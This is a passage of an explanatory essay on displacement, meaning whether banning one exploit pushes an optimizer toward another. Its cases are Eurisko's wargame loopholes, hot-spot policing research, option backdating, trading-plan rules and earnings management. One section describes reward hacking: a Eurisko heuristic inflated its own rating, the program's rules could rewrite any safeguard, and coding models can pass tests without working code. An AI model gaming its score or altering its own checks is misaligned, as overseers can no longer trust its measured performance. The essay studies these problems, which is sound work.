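# Does banning each discovered exploit just push an optimizer to the next one?

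## What it means for misconduct to move, and how to tell

When regulators, police forces or software developers discover a new way of cheating, they usually ban it. The people who relied on it may then stop cheating, or they may switch to another method that isn't banned yet. Criminologists call this switch displacement and have measured it for decades. It also matters in finance, where traders and firms look for ways around each new rule, and in the training of AI models, which can learn to score well on a test without doing the task it is meant to measure. An early case involving a computer program comes from a wargame.

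Eurisko, a program by Douglas Lenat of Stanford University, searched for new ideas by varying old ones, testing the results and keeping what worked. In 1981 Lenat set it to designing fleets for Trillion Credit Squadron, a tournament in which each player spends an imaginary trillion credits on warships and then fights the other players. The rules were more than a hundred pages long. Most entrants brought about 20 large ships, each with one huge gun. Lenat described Eurisko's fleet as 96 ships, most of them slow, thickly armored and armed with many small weapons. It won the national title, although nobody connected with the program had played the game before.

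Several of the fleet's strengths came from quirks of the rulebook that made no naval sense. A hit on the crew cut the number aboard to the next lower power of ten, so Eurisko designed ships that needed 99 people and put 101 on them. The first hit left 100, which was still enough to run the ship. The rules also required every fleet to keep some tonnage out of battle as fuel tenders. Eurisko's tenders were warships, which swapped places with damaged ships from the front line. One tiny, unarmed ship was so agile that no reasonable enemy could hit it. In the final, Lenat explained to his opponent that if Eurisko's fleet were losing, he could leave that ship alone in the line, repair the others behind it and restart the battle as often as he liked. The opponent did a few calculations and surrendered.

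The organizers responded to each quirk separately. They prohibited repairs, which made the unhittable ship pointless, and slowed down how quickly players could swap tenders. Housman (1982), in *Trillion Credit Squadron Tournament Rules Modifications*, drafted fifteen proposals, including limits on missile ammunition, a dice rule to make every ship hittable, and a tighter ban on robot pilots, which players were using to get around a limit on human ones. In comments on the draft, readers already predicted new problems that the rules could cause. One expected players to respond to a proposed rule on concentrated fire by hiding huge warships between two small fighters.

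Eurisko won again in 1982 with a fleet that was nearly the reverse of its first, very fast and completely unarmored. According to Lenat, the rule changes "introduced more new synergies (loopholes) than they eliminated". One new loophole was a ship that sank itself when damaged, so as not to slow the fleet down. The new rules had made most of the old designs illegal or useless, but the general lessons behind them still held and saved time. One was a preference for designs that were almost, but not quite, extreme. Lenat told Johnson (1984), in *Eurisko, the Computer with a Mind of its Own*, that the organizers published the final rules only about a week before the event, which would not have been enough time in the first year. The sequence ended when the organizers said they would discontinue the tournaments if Eurisko entered and won a third time, and Lenat stayed away.

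Nearly all of this rests on Lenat's own account, and he gives an example of the loopholes he mentions but no count. He also gave himself 60 percent of the credit for the first win, since he went through the program's output every twelve hours or so and threw out bad ideas. A later skeptic, in *Replicating Douglas Lenat's Traveller TCS win*, thinks even that gives the program too much credit. The split hardly matters for the question of displacement, because Lenat and the program together kept looking for whatever won, and the rule changes did not stop them.

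Together they were an *optimizer*, meaning anything that searches for what scores best on some measure. Traders and firms are optimizers, and so is a training process together with the model it produces. An *exploit* is a way to score well on the measure while defeating its purpose, like the crew of 101. An exploit doesn't have to break a rule, and Eurisko's didn't. A *patch* is a rule, penalty or technical block that targets one discovered exploit and leaves the rest of the incentive unchanged. For example, the organizers banned repairs, but they still gave the title to whoever won the battles.

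AI researchers use the term *specification gaming*, or reward hacking, for cases where a system scores well on its stated objective without doing what its designers intended. This happened inside Lenat's program Eurisko, which rated its own rules of thumb by their usefulness. One new rule climbed almost to the top of the scale by adding its own name to the list of discoverers whenever the program made a valuable conjecture. Such tricks were hard to prevent because the rules had access to all of the program's code, including any safeguard Lenat might write there. He eventually added a small protected layer that the rest of the program could not modify. In present-day AI, the problem arises mostly in *reinforcement learning*, training that makes a model more likely to repeat whatever earned a high score. If a coding model happens to find a way to pass its tests without writing working code,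 the training strengthens that habit along with the good ones.

*Displacement* is a rise in other kinds of misconduct caused by blocking one kind. *Suppression* is a fall in total misconduct, counting any that was displaced. The two often happen together.

### When patching ends

A simple model shows why a ban can look futile at one moment and work at the next. Suppose an optimizer gets a reward of 5 from honest work and rewards of 10, 8 and 4 from exploits A, B and C, after accounting for effort and the risk of getting caught. It chooses whichever available option has the highest reward.

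| Situation | Honest work pays | Best exploit still open | The optimizer's choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| No ban | 5 | A (10) | A |
| Ban on A | 5 | B (8) | B |
| Ban on A and B | 5 | C (4) | Honest work |
| No ban, honest pay raised | 9 | A (10) | A |
| Ban on A, honest pay raised | 9 | B (8) | Honest work |

After the first ban, anyone who counts only cases of A will report complete success, and anyone who counts all cheating will report complete failure. Neither count would predict that the second ban returns the optimizer to honest work. It does so even though exploit C is still available, because C yields less net reward than honest work. Patching can therefore end once it has closed every exploit that yields more than honest work, even if other exploits remain.

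How long that takes depends on the length of the list, and the model's fixed list of three is an optimistic assumption. If the ban on B opens a new exploit D worth 7, as the 1982 rules opened new designs for Eurisko, the optimizer moves to D and the regulator needs a third ban. The effort of searching also matters. If finding D takes effort equivalent to 3, D yields only 4 and honest work is the better option. An optimizer that can search with little effort will keep going long after a person would have given up. Eurisko took little effort to run by the standards of a human player, and Johnson puts its preparation for the first tournament at some 10,000 simulated battles.

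An *incentive change* alters what is rewarded, so that many exploits lose their value together. Raising honest pay from 5 to 9 removes the advantage of B and would do the same for D, while C had no advantage to begin with. The main benefit is that nobody has to discover B or D first. But A still pays 10, so the raise alone won't change behavior, and the regulator must also ban A to end the misconduct.

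After the raise, whoever pays for honest work pays 4 more for it, including to people who would never have cheated. The alternative is to lower what exploits earn. For example, an employer that stops paying bonuses for the number of accounts opened makes every trick for opening fake ones unprofitable. But the employer will still want to reward something, and the new measure will have its own exploits. The choice between banning and changing incentives therefore depends on three things that are fixed in the model: how many exploits beat honest work, how many of those are known, and whether each ban creates more. An argument from AI safety, discussed later, is that an optimizer whose objective stays the same may also tend to pick the permitted option most like the banned one.

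### The displacement share

A single optimizer either moves to another kind of cheating or stops, but when there are many, those with a good alternative may move while others stop, so displacement is measured as a fraction. The *displacement share* is the rise in other kinds of misconduct caused by a ban, divided by the fall in the banned kind. If a ban cuts the banned kind by 100 cases and causes other kinds to rise by 30, the share is 0.3 and total cases fall by 70. A share of 0 means that no misconduct moved, and a share of 1 means that all of it did, so the total did not fall. The share can exceed 1 if people learned something worse from the ban or if it opened new possibilities. It can also be negative if other misconduct fell as well.

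Counting cases treats them all as equal, and they seldom are. Suppose the 100 cases that disappeared cost their victims $1,000 each, and the 30 new ones cost $10,000 each. The ban removed $100,000 of harm and added $300,000, so the share measured in money is 3, and total harm rose by $200,000 even though there were 70 fewer cases. If the costs were the other way round, the ban could reduce harm even with a share of 1 by count. *Hot spots policing of small geographic areas effects on crime* (Braga, Turchan and colleagues, 2019) includes a randomized trial from England's West Midlands with a similar problem. Street crimes and calls about antisocial behavior fell by 14 percent in the areas that got extra policing, compared with those that did not, but an index that weights crimes by their severity went up.

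Estimating the share of misconduct that moved requires measuring the alternatives as well as the banned conduct, with steady effort and preferably since before the ban. Investigators who have just dealt with one scheme tend to look for the next, so they may find more of it only because they are looking harder. It is just as easy to make the opposite error and conclude that a ban stopped misconduct when it moved to a form that is harder to detect.

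We also need a comparison group, because misconduct rises and falls for reasons unrelated to the ban. In the earlier example, if similar firms outside the ban had 20 extra cases of the same kinds over the same period, with no change in the banned kind, then only 10 of the 30 extra cases are plausibly due to the ban, and the share drops from 0.3 to 0.1. For rules that apply to a whole country at once, there may be no good comparison group, which is a large part of why the evidence from finance is weaker than that from policing.

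Regulators often announce misconduct years after it began, so the order of their announcements can wrongly suggest displacement. Suppose a government bans one practice in 2005 and investigators expose another in 2008. If the second practice started in 2003, the ban did not cause it to begin, though the ban may still have made it grow. To tell, one needs to know when the conduct occurred and how much of it there was, as well as when investigators exposed it. This matters for scandals that overlap in time, such as those over rigged interest rates and currencies.

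### What happened when police measured it

Police researchers have had the best opportunity to meet these requirements, because a city can put extra officers on some streets and not others, then track crime in the surrounding blocks. A rise in crime there is displacement. Crime there may also fall, perhaps because offenders don't know where the extra patrols stop. Criminologists call this a diffusion of benefits, and it is a negative displacement share in the arithmetic above.

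In 2009 Rob Guerette and Kate Bowers reviewed evaluations of situational crime prevention, which means making crimes harder or less rewarding to commit, for instance with better locks. Of more than 200 evaluations, 102 allowed some examination of displacement or diffusion, with 574 separate checks among them. Displacement appeared in 26 percent of those checks and diffusion in 27 percent. The 26 percent measures how often researchers saw signs that crime had moved, not how much of it moved. Most of the evaluations could not show how much moved because, as the Center for Problem-Oriented Policing cautions, they did not allow a comparison between the crime displaced and the crime prevented. Many also had weak designs. In the 13 that had enough data for the comparison, the displacement tended to be smaller than the gain.

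Later reviews had similar findings. Braga and colleagues reviewed 65 studies of hot spots policing, which concentrates police work on the corners, bars and blocks where crime clusters. The studies, 27 of them randomized trials, included 78 separate tests, and crime or disorder fell noticeably in 62 of these. Researchers looked for displacement or diffusion in only 46 tests, where diffusion was the more likely result. The UK College of Policing's *Hot spots policing* reports a small but statistically significant pooled diffusion of benefits, though one study found statistically significant displacement. An earlier review, *Spatial displacement and diffusion of benefits among geographically focused policing initiatives*, also found diffusion more likely. *Displacement of crime and diffusion of crime control benefits* reviewed 43 nonrandomized studies of areas larger than hot spots and concluded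 that displacement was not common.

Most of these studies had another main purpose, but *Does Crime Just Move Around the Corner?* (2026) reprints a study from Jersey City, New Jersey, that was designed to measure displacement. Researchers followed one prostitution site and one drug site through six months of intensive policing, interviewed arrested offenders, and had observers watch the surrounding blocks. According to the summary in Braga and colleagues, prostitution fell by 45 percent at the first site and drug activity fell by 58 percent at the second. The nearby blocks improved too. The researchers had also planned to include a burglary site, but they dropped it because the police never delivered enough of the treatment there.

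Crime may have moved in more than the one case the review found significant, because a modest rise spread over a few surrounding blocks is hard to distinguish from chance. Individual studies in the review report displacement in several cities. In Philadelphia, foot patrols cut violent street crime by 23 percent in a randomized trial with 120 hot spots. Some of it moved to nearby streets, but less than the patrols had prevented, so the displacement share was between 0 and 1. A trial in Sacramento also reduced crime at the targeted places and found signs of displacement around them. In Jacksonville, Florida, officers tried to change the conditions behind the violence instead of just patrolling, which is closer to an incentive change than to a patch. Street violence dropped by a third, but there was displacement there too.

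The most serious challenge to the reviews comes from Bogotá. In *Place-Based Interventions at Scale*, Blattman, Green and colleagues (2021) randomly assigned 1,919 streets in a trial of extra city services and eight months of doubled police patrols. The city had expected nearby streets to benefit, because that was the consensus among criminologists. Instead, crime appeared to move to those streets in most cases, especially property crime. According to a working-paper version, total crime was unlikely to have fallen by more than 2 to 3 percent. The direct effects were too modest and imprecise to give an exact displacement share, but the results are consistent with a high share for property crime. The paper also reports suggestive evidence that homicide and rape fell by 5 percent across the city.

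This is one trial against dozens, but it deserves more weight than a simple count would give it. It was far larger than the typical study in the reviews, and it was designed to deal with spillovers between neighboring streets, which are often an afterthought in smaller studies.

Blattman and colleagues offer an explanation that would reconcile some of the findings. Crimes with a sustained motive, such as theft by someone who needs money, may move when police block them, while crimes of passion, once prevented, may never happen. Results from Newark, New Jersey, fit this explanation. When police concentrated on a violent area there, robbery shifted to nearby blocks and to other hours, while assaults and shootings fell in those blocks and hours. Results from Mesa, Arizona, do not fit it, since the crimes that moved there were offenses against persons and disorder. The explanation is still a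 conjecture. If it is right, averages that combine bar fights with burglary will understate how readily misconduct moves when someone has a steady financial reason for it.

Another problem with applying the policing studies to firms or software is that they looked mainly at whether crime moved to the next street. A bank that loses one profitable trick looks for a different one, and researchers have rarely studied the equivalents of that in crime. Of the inspections that Guerette and Bowers counted, only 5 percent checked whether crime had moved to other times, and 36 percent of those found that it had. About 14 percent checked for a switch to other targets, and a third of those found one. Among those that checked for movement to other places, 23 percent found it. The first two groups are small, and researchers may have checked mostly where they already suspected something, so the higher rates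 are a reason for concern but not reliable estimates.

Switching methods is the closest parallel in ordinary crime to what a banned trader does. Bowers, Shane Johnson and Alex Hirschfield studied an example in 2004, a scheme that closed off access to the backs of houses. After a delay, burglars began entering by the front more often, but burglary in the area still fell substantially.

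## Executives' timing of stock options and share sales

US law requires company executives to report the stock options they receive and the shares they sell, so researchers can compare these reports with share prices. In 2002, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates US financial markets, tightened the deadline for reporting option grants. Manipulation of the grants fell by about half afterwards. In 2022, the SEC tightened the rules for prearranged share sales, but researchers disagree about whether this reduced executives' profits from good timing.

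### How backdating works

A stock option gives an executive the right to buy shares from the company later at a fixed price, the exercise price. Companies usually set this price at the market price on the day they grant the option, so that the executive profits only if the shares rise.

Suppose a board grants its chief executive options on 100,000 shares on June 1, when the shares trade at $30. If the paperwork gives the grant date as April 20, when they traded at $20, the exercise price is $20 instead of $30, and the executive already has a gain of $10 a share, or $1 million, on June 1. If the shares later reach $35, he makes $1.5 million instead of $500,000. The extra $1 million comes from the other shareholders, because the company sells him the shares for that much less.

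A company could openly grant options at $20 when its shares cost $30, but it had to count the discount as pay. Heron and Lie explain in *Does backdating explain the stock price pattern around executive stock option grants?* (2007) that the accounting rules of the time let companies record no expense for options granted at the market price. With a $10 discount on 100,000 options, a company would have had to report a $1 million expense and could also have lost a tax deduction. Backdating let companies give executives the discount without reporting it. In 2003 the SEC accused the software company Peregrine Systems of looking back over the weeks between board meetings and choosing the day with the lowest share price as the grant date. According to the SEC, Peregrine understated its expenses by about $90 million this way.

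### The two-day rule

Until August 2002, executives reported option grants on a form due 45 days after the end of the company's fiscal year. For a grant in January, the deadline could be more than a year away, which left time to choose the grant date with hindsight. Since August 29, 2002, they have had to report each grant within two business days, and the SEC publishes the report a day after receiving it. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act, which Congress passed after the accounting scandals at Enron and WorldCom, set the new deadline.

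Hiding the discount already broke the accounting rules, but the deadline also took away the time that backdating requires. To claim a grant date of April 20, the executive in the example would now have to file his report about six weeks late, and anyone could see the gap between the two dates. If he files on time, he can backdate the grant by only two days. The deadline is still a patch, because a low exercise price is worth as much to him as before. But it works without an investigator having to prove what the board decided and when.

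In *On the Timing of CEO Stock Option Awards* (2005), Erik Lie showed that share prices tended to fall before unscheduled option grants and rise afterward. Earlier researchers had attributed the rise to the practice of granting options shortly before good news, now called *spring-loading*. Lie doubted that this fully explained the pattern, because part of the movement came from the stock market as a whole, which executives would need extraordinary forecasting ability to predict.

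The new deadline made it possible to test the two explanations, because spring-loading works however quickly the executive reports the grant, but backdating requires a delay. Heron and Lie compared grants from before and after August 2002 using abnormal returns, which are share price movements beyond those expected given the market. The average abnormal return was roughly six times as large before the rule as after it in the week before a grant, and five times as large in the week after a grant. Under the new rule, the pattern disappeared when executives reported a grant within a day. It remained when they took longer, and tended to be stronger the longer they took. Most of what had looked like spring-loading was therefore backdating.

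Heron and Lie (2009), in *What Fraction of Stock Option Grants to Top Executives Have Been Backdated*, estimated how common manipulation was. For 39,888 grants at 7,774 companies, they compared the stock's return in the 20 trading days after the grant with its return in the 20 trading days before. If nobody manipulates the dates, the later return should be higher about half the time. With random dates for the same companies, it was higher 48 percent of the time.

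Suppose that 20 out of 100 grants are backdated, and that all 20 have a higher return after the grant date than before it. The other 80 split evenly, so 40 grants have a lower return afterward. The manipulated share is therefore 1 minus twice the fraction with a lower return afterward, or 1 − 2 × 0.4 = 0.2. In the real data, the return was higher afterward for 57 percent of grants, which implies that about 14 percent were manipulated.

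The most useful figures are for grants priced at the market with no regular annual date, because executives had both the chance and a reason to backdate them. Heron and Lie estimate that 23.0 percent of these grants were manipulated before the rule and 10.0 percent after it. Under the new rule, the share was 7.0 percent for grants reported on time and 19.9 percent for those reported late, which is close to the earlier rate. Late reports covered less than a quarter of the grants but nearly half of the manipulated ones. Some manipulation among grants reported on time is unsurprising, because even two days of hindsight are valuable. Across all types of grants, the estimate for those reported within one day was 0.3 percent.

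The rule applied to all US public companies at once, so this comparison has no control group. The scandals of 2001 and 2002 had also made investors more suspicious, and that alone may have discouraged some backdating. That suspicion would not easily explain why the pattern vanished among the fastest filers and persisted among the slowest. However, executives chose when to file, and those with nothing to hide probably filed sooner, so the contrast partly reflects differences between the executives themselves.

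Many executives ignored the new deadline. M.P. Narayanan and Nejat Seyhun studied more than 638,000 option grants from August 2002 to the end of 2004. According to the University of Michigan's *Executives continue to play dating games with stock options*, nearly a quarter of executives reported late, and about 10 percent were more than a month late. Narayanan and Seyhun estimated that reporting 30 days late could raise the value of a grant of one million shares by about 8 percent, or $1.2 million. The average delay fell from nearly 18 days in 2002 to just over 8 in 2004, and in Heron and Lie's sample the share of grants reported on time rose from 66 percent in late 2002 to 87 percent in 2005. Much of the manipulation that continued after the rule was thus the old exploit, used by people who missed the deadline. Stricter enforcement could have reduced it further without any new rule.

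### What took backdating's place

The most obvious substitute for choosing a grant date in the past is spring-loading, in which an executive arranges to receive options shortly before the company announces good results. If many executives had switched to this, share prices would have kept rising after promptly reported grants. The estimate of 0.3 percent suggests that few had done so by 2005, although companies that report within a day may be unusually careful. More recently, *Insider Trading After the 2022 Rule 10b5-1 Amendment* (Kim, Kim and Rajgopal, 2025) found that in the two years or so before the 2022 amendments took effect, shares did slightly worse than the market in the 30 days after an option grant, whereas spring-loading would have led them to do better.

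Narayanan and Seyhun described another possibility, which they called forward-dating. If the share price is falling when the board approves a grant, the executive can wait and name a later day, when the price is lower, as the grant date. Suppose the board acts on June 1, when the shares cost $30, and they fall to $24 by June 20. Giving June 20 as the grant date saves the executive $6 a share. A report filed on June 21 would look prompt, since only the board's records would show the delay. But share prices would tend to fall before such grants, and Heron and Lie's method would count that as manipulation. They found almost none among grants reported within a day, so forward-dating of this kind was probably rare.

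The best evidence that misconduct shifted to a new method comes from option grants with dates fixed in advance. By March 2007, 257 companies had announced internal reviews of their option grants or come under federal investigation, and many firms began to schedule grants to avoid suspicion. A grant can't be backdated if everyone already knows its date, but a chief executive who knows the date has a reason to want a low share price that day. If he holds back good news and the shares trade at $28 instead of $30, options on 100,000 shares gain $200,000 in value once the news is out.

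*Right on Schedule* (Daines, McQueen and Schonlau, 2018) found that share prices did abnormally badly before scheduled grants and abnormally well afterward. The pattern depended on how much the chief executive stood to gain and how much influence he had over the price. A study of large US firms from 2009 to 2013, summarized by the University of South Carolina (2019), suggests one way companies produced this pattern. They used less positive language in their press releases during the six weeks before the chief executive received options, especially if he was underpaid.

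This looks like displacement, because firms adopted schedules in response to the backdating scandal, and the schedules created the new opportunity. The dates also fit, since Heron and Lie found signs of manipulation in only 0.9 percent of grants from 1996 to 2005 that were made within a day of the previous year's date. But the practice may be older than the scandal. Aboody and Kasznik reported in 2000 that prices rose after grants that appeared to be scheduled, in a sample from 1992 to 1996. Lie later showed that their loose definition of a scheduled grant left room for backdating, and that the pattern weakened under a stricter definition.

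The displacement share, meaning how much of their backdating gains executives recovered by depressing stock prices, is hard to estimate. It would require comparing what executives gained from depressed prices with what executives at the same firms had earlier gained from backdating. The share is probably well below 1, because pushing a stock price down takes effort and can only go so far, whereas a backdater could pick the lowest price of the past few months.

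### Trading plans and their abuse

Executives can also profit by timing their share sales. US law forbids them to trade on important information that the public doesn't have. They often have such information, but may also have legitimate reasons to sell, such as paying for a house. In 2000 the SEC addressed this with Rule 10b5-1, under which an executive with no inside information can set up a plan to sell, for example, 5,000 shares on the first Monday of each month. If one of the sales comes just before bad news, the plan gives her a defense against a charge of insider trading.

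The original rule required no wait between adopting a plan and selling. An executive who expected bad results in three weeks could adopt a plan and sell the following week. This was illegal, since she had to adopt the plan in good faith and without inside information, but the plan made the sale look innocent. She could also set up several overlapping plans and cancel the sales that would have come before good news.

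In *SEC Rule 10b5-1 and Insiders' Strategic Trade* (2009), Jagolinzer found that executives' sales under 10b5-1 plans tended to follow good performance and precede bad performance, and were more profitably timed than sales by colleagues without plans. In 2021 Larcker and colleagues identified three warning signs of abuse: a short wait before the first sale, a plan for just one sale, and a plan that starts selling right before an earnings announcement. *The Wall Street Journal* reported in 2022 that executives made about a fifth of their sales within 60 days of adopting a plan. Those sellers earned $500 million more than if they had waited three months.

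Fich, Parrino and Tran found that chief executives made smaller abnormal profits on sales inside the plans than outside them. But the McCombs School of Business' *SEC Insider Trading Rule Has Loopholes* reports that chief executives who sold a large part of their holdings profited as much inside the plans as outside them. The plans therefore seem to have restrained executives least when the most money was at stake.

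Researchers exposed the abuse of these plans after the two-day rule had made backdating harder, but the plans date from 2000, two years before the rule, so their abuse can't simply be a result of it. Abusing a plan also isn't a direct substitute for backdating. An executive can do both, backdating options to buy shares at a lower price and timing a plan to sell them at a higher one. Plan abuse may have grown after 2002 for many reasons, and Jagolinzer's comparison between colleagues would not show whether the two-day rule was one of them.

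### The 2022 amendments

The SEC adopted amendments in December 2022 that closed several loopholes at once when they took effect in early 2023, as A&O Shearman's *SEC changes requirements for Rule 10b5-1 plans* and Kim and colleagues describe.

| Weakness | What the amendments require |
|---|---|
| Selling soon after adopting a plan | Directors and officers must wait at least 90 days, and until two business days after the company reports on the quarter in which they adopted the plan, up to a maximum of 120 days. Other people must wait 30 days. Companies face no waiting period. |
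| Keeping several plans and canceling some | People other than companies generally cannot have overlapping plans. |
| Using a plan for one well-timed sale | They can use only one single-sale plan in any 12 months. |
| Adopting a plan with inside information | Directors and officers must certify that they have none. Good faith is required for the whole life of the plan. |
| Little public information about plans | Companies must disclose in their next quarterly or annual report when directors or officers adopt, change or end a plan. Reports of share sales have a checkbox for plan sales. |
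| Granting options around important news | Companies must separately disclose grants made from four business days before such news to one day after it. |
| Backdating gifts of shares | Insiders must report gifts within two business days. |

The amendments left executives free to sell without a plan, an obvious next route for misconduct. In its final rule, the SEC warned that a shift to trading outside plans could reduce or cancel out the amendments' benefits. The American Bar Association predicted that a long waiting period would lead people with legitimate reasons for selling to use other methods.

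### Two evaluations with different results

Both main evaluations judge executives by what happens to the share price after they sell. If it regularly falls relative to the market, executives are avoiding losses, probably because they know something that buyers don't.

Kim and colleagues analyzed 174,634 sales by officers and directors from 2021 to 2024. Among plan sales with a known adoption date, the share made within 90 days of adopting the plan fell from 31.1 percent before the amendments to 1.7 percent afterward. Many of the sales moved to between 90 and 120 days after adoption. The losses that executives avoided through plan sales also shrank, by 1.9 percent of the shares' value over the 30 days after a sale and 6.3 percent over 180 days. The 180-day reduction is about $21,000 for the median plan sale of about $335,000. Executives were also less likely to sell under a plan before disappointing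 earnings.

Divakaruni, Hvide and Tveiten (2025), in *Regulatory Reform and Opportunistic Insider Trading*, linked 158,000 sales to the dates when executives had adopted their plans. They agree that executives used to profit substantially from the loopholes and that the amendments closed them. But executives' abnormal returns did not decline.

| | Kim and colleagues | Divakaruni and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
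| Sample | 174,634 sales by officers and directors, 2021–2024, inside and outside plans | 158,000 sales by executives, linked to plan adoption dates |
| Method | Comparison before and after, with sales outside plans as a control group | Quasi-experimental study of the reform |
| Were the loopholes closed? | Yes, sales within 90 days almost ended | Yes |
| Did executives profit less from timing? | Yes on plan sales, and slightly on other sales | No |
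| Where did the misconduct go? | Mostly disappeared, with little move to sales outside plans | Possibly to the edge of what the new rules allow |

Displacement could have distorted Kim and colleagues' comparison, because any informed sales that moved out of plans would have joined the control group and made plan sales look better by comparison. To check for this, the researchers followed executives who, before the amendments, had sold at least once within 90 days of adopting a plan. These executives made far fewer plan sales after the amendments, but about as many sales outside plans as before. This suggests a displacement share near 0, although sales outside plans might have fallen without the amendments.

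Some misconduct continued outside plans. After the amendments, other executives' sales outside plans became less suspicious, but the former fast sellers' sales did not improve significantly. Fast sellers made 69 percent of the sales in the sample, so a smaller group of determined abusers among them could have switched methods without much effect on the group's average.

Other events may explain part of the improvement. The stock market fell for much of 2022 and rose strongly after the amendments. Executives' gains from plan sales still shrank when Kim and colleagues left out the months of falling prices, but the results were weaker when they extended the pre-amendment period back to 2006. In March 2023, as the amendments were taking effect, US authorities also announced the first criminal prosecution for insider trading under such a plan, against Terren Peizer, the chief executive of the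 health company Ontrak, who had begun selling three days after adopting his plan. The case may have deterred other executives as much as the new rules did.

A third evaluation, by Brochet and colleagues, supports the more favorable view. It found that plan sales fell sharply in volume and profitability, according to CRA's *Insider Trading & Market Manipulation Literature Watch* (2025). Executives also became less likely to sell outside plans, whereas displacement should have made them more likely to.

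### What could reconcile them

Divakaruni and colleagues suggest that firms may have policed themselves before the reform. If so, some of the worst trades had already stopped by the time the amendments took effect, and profits had less room to fall. In *Interpreting the Effects of Rule 10b5-1 Reform*, a published commentary on Kim and colleagues' paper, Honigsberg and Jackson (2026) describe how this could have happened, though they don't discuss Divakaruni and colleagues' study. They point out that companies' own insider trading policies are often stricter than the law. From 2020 on, regulators and law firms urged companies to tighten these policies. One law firm advised clients in November 2022 to adopt waiting periods before the SEC required them.

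Few companies seem to have followed that advice. In Kim and colleagues' data, the share of plan sales made within 90 days stayed around 30 percent until the amendments took effect, then dropped at once. Firms may still have become stricter in other ways, for example by having lawyers examine each plan more closely, which would reduce executives' profits without changing how soon they sold.

Honigsberg and Jackson find the evidence of a decline in opportunistic trading compelling, but they doubt that the legal restrictions caused all of it. The improvement was greatest at firms with historically weak controls. Kim and colleagues take this to mean that the rule had the most effect where there was the most abuse, but Honigsberg and Jackson think it equally plausible that these firms had the most room to improve their own policies. Company policies matter for displacement because a company lawyer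 who reviews all of an executive's trades can also stop those that the new rule doesn't cover. The small improvement in sales outside plans fits this explanation and resembles the diffusion of benefits that police researchers found near hot spots.

Divakaruni and colleagues also suggest that executives moved their opportunistic trades to just after the 90-day wait that the new rule requires. Some inside information stays valuable for longer than that. An executive who knows that a product will fail next year can adopt a plan now, wait three months and still sell in time. The cluster of sales just after 90 days fits this explanation, but honest executives who want to sell as soon as they are allowed to would produce the same cluster. Share returns after the sales should distinguish the two explanations, but the studies disagree about those returns. Kim and colleagues found that shares no longer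 fell after plan sales on average.

The studies may also be measuring different things. The average return per sale can stay the same while total profit falls. Suppose executives make 100 informed sales and avoid a loss of $20,000 on each, for a total of $2 million. If the amendments stop 30 of those sales without changing the rest, the average stays at $20,000 but the total falls to $1.4 million. Kim and colleagues and Brochet and colleagues both found fewer plan sales, so this could explain some of the disagreement. It can't explain all of it, because both also found that plan sales became less profitable.

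Missing dates are another possible cause. Before the amendments, executives disclosed the adoption date for only about half of plan sales, and afterward for about 80 percent. If executives with the most to hide tended to leave out the date, a study that relies on those disclosures could miss some of the worst early trades and understate the improvement.

Informed selling under plans probably fell, since two of the three evaluations found lower profits. Of those two, one found no increase in sales outside plans and the other found a decrease. How far executives' total profits from inside information fell is much less certain. If those profits didn't fall at all, and self-policing isn't the reason, the displacement share measured in money would be close to 1.

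Canceling trading plans remains a possible exploit. Kim and colleagues found 311 cases from June 2023 to June 2025 in which insiders ended a plan early, and share prices tended to rise afterward. Companies disclosed these cancellations an average of 82 days later. No comprehensive record exists from before the amendments, so nobody can tell whether the new rules made cancellations more or less common.

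### Gifts of shares and research spending

The amendments also ended a reporting delay that the 2002 rule had left in place. An executive who gives shares to charity can deduct their market value, so she benefits from dating the gift on a day when the price was high. If she gives 50,000 shares, dating the gift on a day when they traded at $40 instead of $32 raises her deduction by $400,000. Until 2023 she could report a gift as late as 45 days after the end of the fiscal year, much as executives had once done with options. Michigan Ross, the University of Michigan's business school, notes that the SEC's new two-day deadline follows a proposal by Seyhun and colleagues.

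Kim and colleagues found that the average delay in reporting gifts fell from 55 days to 5. Before the change, share prices tended to peak around the date of gifts worth more than $1 million and then decline. Afterward, the decline disappeared. As with options, a short reporting deadline seems to have worked well against backdating. The total value of gifts didn't fall.

But the deadline may have had an unexpected drawback. A 2026 study by researchers at the University of Cincinnati and Penn State, which Jenkins (2026) describes in *Insider Reporting of Gifts*, links it to lower spending on research and development. The proposed explanation is that risky research makes a company's share price swing more, which helps an executive who can backdate gifts to a peak, so having to report gifts promptly gives her less reason to support risky projects.

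The researchers compared firms whose insiders had often made gifts on days when the share price was unusually high with other firms. After the reform, the first group cut research spending significantly. The cuts were largest where well-timed gifts were likely most valuable and where insiders had more influence over investment. The researchers found no corresponding cut at firms whose insiders had a history of opportunistic plan sales, which makes it less likely that other parts of the amendments were responsible.

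That is a stronger design than a simple before-and-after comparison, but the firms in the first group were not chosen at random. Gifts can coincide with more extreme peaks at companies with volatile share prices, and these companies may have cut research after 2022 for other reasons, such as higher interest rates. The check against plan sellers helps only if those firms faced similar pressures. The link between gift reporting and research spending is therefore plausible but needs confirmation, ideally from a reform that applied to only some firms.

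## Company accounts after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act

The Sarbanes-Oxley Act of 2002, which also set the two-day deadline for reporting option grants, was mainly an attempt to stop companies from misreporting their profits. Researchers often cite its aftermath as an example of displacement, saying that managers stopped inflating profits through accounting estimates and started doing it through business decisions, such as cutting research. There is good evidence that managers manipulated estimates less, at least for some years, but much weaker evidence that they turned to business decisions instead.

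### Two ways to raise reported profit

A company's profit for the year differs from the cash it took in minus the cash it paid out, because accountants also count sales that customers haven't paid for yet and subtract estimated costs, such as customers' debts that the company doesn't expect to collect. These adjustments are called *accruals*. Many depend on judgment, so a manager can raise reported profit by choosing optimistic estimates, a practice known as *accrual earnings management*.

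*Real earnings management* means changing what a company does to reach a profit target. A company can postpone research, or offer discounts in December to customers who would have paid full price in January. A manufacturer can also make more than it sells. If a factory has fixed costs of $1 million, making 20,000 units instead of 10,000 lowers the fixed cost per unit from $100 to $50. If the company sells only 10,000, it records half of the $1 million as inventory instead of an expense, and this year's profit is $500,000 higher.

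Gerakos, Rabe and Resutek (2025), in *Distinguishing accruals-based from real-based earnings management*, compare the two methods with an example. A company normally has sales of $100 million, expenses of $60 million and a profit of $40 million. In the second year its sales drop to $90 million, and the managers want to hide the drop. They can assume that customer defaults will be $10 million lower than they really expect, or cut advertising by $10 million.

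| Profit ($ million) | Year 1 | Year 2 | Year 3 | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No manipulation | 40 | 30 | 40 | 110 |
| Optimistic estimate of bad debts | 40 | 40 | 30 | 110 |
| Advertising cut | 40 | 40 | 25 | 105 |

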